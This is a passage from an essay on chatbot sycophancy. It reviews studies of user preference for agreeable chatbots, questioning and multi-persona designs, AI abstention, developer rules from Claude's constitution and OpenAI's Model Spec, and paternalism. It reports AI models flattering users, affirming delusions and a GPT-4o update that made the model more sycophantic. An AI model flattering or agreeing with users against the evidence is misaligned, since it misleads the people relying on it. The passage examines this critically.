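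Other experiments also find that people prefer agreement, though not overwhelmingly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging one were more likely to call its advice objective. Fortune (2026) reports that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic AI, which gives companies little reason to change it.

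A chatbot also has to be selective about when it objects. If it objects to every plan, users learn nothing from the fact that it objected, only from the argument it gives. Some people already discount a chatbot that disagrees with them, and constant objections would give them a good reason to.

A chatbot can contradict users without challenging them. Cheng (2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did not. Here the chatbot flatters the user by disagreeing with them. An instruction to disagree more often could produce more replies like this.

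### Asking questions

Questions work best when the user has information that the chatbot lacks. If the chatbot asks the man whether he has ever reacted badly to a similar drug, it can correct its answer, and he learns that the answer depended on his past reactions. Asking what he thinks of the trials would be less useful, because he has no way to judge them.

Li and colleagues' questioning chatbot led people to reconsider their views before a group discussion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews other attempts. In one study of 94 university students working on research projects, those whose chatbot asked Socratic questions got higher marks and scored higher on reflective thinking. In another, a questioning chatbot did better than an ordinary one, but the students were simulated. Students have time set aside for learning, but the man wants to know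 whether to fill a prescription. If he has to answer six questions first, he may go to a chatbot that simply tells him.

### Showing several viewpoints

Ghosh and colleagues propose replacing a chatbot's single voice with a *multi-persona interface*, in which several characters answer at once. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, and the user can change how many there are and how much they differ. They argue that a single polished answer leaves users with nothing to do, whereas users given competing answers have to compare them and decide. The idea comes partly from multiplayer games in which players in different roles each see only part of the situation and have to combine what they know.

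Nobody has tested this proposal. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed existing research, and they call for long-term studies comparing such an interface with an ordinary chatbot. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. That influence could make people either more open to argument or more conformist. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that personas that all lean the same way could increase the pressure to agree.

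A more basic difficulty is that the personas would usually run on the same model. If the model has no record of the friend's trial, the Skeptic cannot raise it and the Fact Checker cannot check it. The man might mistake agreement among the four personas for agreement among four sources, although it would be little better as evidence than one answer. He could also learn little from the Skeptic's objections alone, since its role is to object whether or not the claim is true. Ghosh and colleagues expect that users may learn to anticipate a persona and ignore it, and that comparing several answers will tire some people.

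The design is more promising when people disagree about values. A user who asks whether a city should restrict cars may learn from a shopkeeper's view and a cyclist's view, even if one model wrote both.

### Holding back advice

A chatbot can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 people in the final sample each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose first, then saw the AI's message and could change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

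For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth. The researchers picked those two at random, so the missing advice did not reflect real doubt. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the participant's own choice, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it. They counted the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skill highest as "experts", although these people may have had no training.

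| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched to the AI's option | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who switched | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Experts' mental burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Other participants' mental burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Experts and the other participants responded differently to the AI's silences, and the difference was statistically significant. The fall among the other participants could be due to chance. Among the experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline. When their first choice was poor, experts whose AI always advised accepted its correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Experts whose AI was sometimes silent accepted its correction 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

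Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of dealing with advice. When a recommendation conflicts with their own view, confident people have to work out whether to give way, so occasionally getting no recommendation gives them a rest. Less confident people find the decision itself hard, so getting no recommendation brings them no relief.

The burden scores fit this explanation, but they account for little of the effect. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that reduced burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of about 15. They also report that almost no effect remained after they controlled for burden, but their model assumed that the remaining effect was the same for experts and everyone else. Since the two groups moved in opposite directions, their remaining effects could have cancelled out. Participants also rated their burden only after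 finishing the decisions.

All the advice in the experiment was good, so the results cannot show whether the experts had become more open to good advice or just more compliant. The experiment also did not test whether they would listen to anyone other than the AI.

A real system would withhold the answers it is least sure of, which also makes the answers it does give more reliable but can leave the user with fewer right answers overall. Suppose a chatbot that gets 90 questions in 100 right stays silent on the 20 it is least sure of, of which it would have got 12 right. It is then right on 78 of the 80 it answers, or 97.5%. If the user answers the other 20 alone and gets ten right, he ends up with 88 right answers instead of 90. If he takes them to a pharmacist who gets 16 right, he ends up with 94. Withholding answers therefore helps when the user has a better source to turn to, and it also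 exposes him to another person's arguments. When he has no better source, a doubtful answer with a clear warning is more useful than silence.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is used to train them. Askell and Carlsmith write in it that people's relationships with AI should respect their "epistemic autonomy", roughly their ability to reason and form beliefs for themselves. They give this as one reason for Claude to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome, and they rule out white lies.

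Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable when it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. It should not be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that is against the person's real interest.

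This standard is sensible but hard to apply during a conversation, because what people would endorse depends on what they know. The neighbour would endorse his reliance on the chatbot that came with his phone until he learned that it had got worse. User ratings are a poor substitute for reflection. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

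The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). According to OpenAI's summary of the February 2025 version, the section "Seek the truth together" says that models should not steer users with an agenda, and should clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes a line from the same version, under which the model should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and may push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests.

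The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a case in which a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for one candidate asks the model to change his view, so that he can test his beliefs. The model should agree, and offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests. It should not tailor its persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. This caution is reasonable, given that personalised arguments moved Rahman and colleagues' investors further without making the advice seem any better to them. But relevant information is hard to separate from tailored persuasion, since choosing which facts suit a father of two daughters is already a way of influencing him.

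The models do not always meet the aims stated in these documents. The February 2025 Spec was already public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to reverse the change three days later. According to Lee, OpenAI explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened an older one that limited sycophancy. In September 2026, all the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey still favoured the user's side.

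Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and they promise to report where it does. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the document explains little about how it is used in training. Without that explanation, outsiders have to judge the result by testing the model.

Such tests suggest that developers could reduce sycophancy if they chose to. Lee describes a study by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user made them affirm delusions 73.8% less often. No real users took part, so the study cannot show whether the instruction would prevent harm or whether people would keep using a chatbot that followed it.

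### Is deliberate challenge paternalistic?

If the chatbot makes the man defend his view before it answers his question about a drug, it gives him a lesson in reasoning he did not ask for. That is paternalistic, because it overrides his choice for his own good. Askell and Carlsmith share some of this worry, and they list lecturing, needless caveats and condescension among the things Claude should avoid. Lee adds that a chatbot may be accurate but cruel if it begins by rebutting someone who needs comfort.

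Challenge can also make a reliable tool worse. A user who comes to doubt all its answers equally will fall well short of being four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Someone with a quick question about whether two common medicines mix safely would do better with a plain answer and a link.

These are good objections to withholding an answer as an exercise, but they are much weaker against telling people something they may not want to hear. If the chatbot mentions the friend's trial, the man still makes the decision, with more information. Leaving out the trial because he seems to want reassurance limits his choice, and he cannot complain about an omission he does not know about.

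Letting users choose how much a chatbot challenges them would remove much of the remaining paternalism. Lee suggests giving them this choice, with less agreement as the default for counselling and major decisions. The default would matter a great deal, because people can recognise sycophancy and still be swayed by it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, participants who called their chatbot a "yes-man" still felt drawn to it. One participant half-wished that the chatbot would argue back more.

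A better reply to the charge of paternalism is that a chatbot should treat factual and contested questions differently. On a factual question with good evidence, it should give the answer, its source and how sure it is, and object only if the user has something wrong. Using several personas would make a settled question look open. On a contested question, where informed people disagree because of their values, it can set out the main positions without choosing one. Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent in this way about its own opinions on subjects such as abortion.

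On a personal question, such as a quarrel, a chatbot is often most useful when it asks about the person who is absent. Therapists similarly challenge avoidant thinking and complicate one-sided accounts, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out. A chatbot can do this gently, and it can comfort someone without telling them that they were right.

The reply is persuasive, but somebody has to decide which questions are contested. The public, for example, argues about vaccines far more than specialists do. A chatbot that treats every public dispute as open will make weak claims seem more credible than they are, while one that follows the specialists will seem biased to people who distrust them. Following the specialists is better for factual claims, provided that the chatbot says whose judgement it is following, so that users can question that choice.

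Many questions also combine a factual question with a personal judgment. It is a factual question whether the statin lowers the man's risk from four in a hundred to three, but he has to decide whether that is worth a daily pill and possibly sore legs. If the chatbot says "The drug is probably worth taking," it combines the two, and he may think he shouldn't change his mind unless his friend can refute the trials. If the chatbot had separated them, his friend could have accepted every figure and still argued that, for a man who loves running, lowering the risk by one in a hundred is not worth the risk of sore legs.
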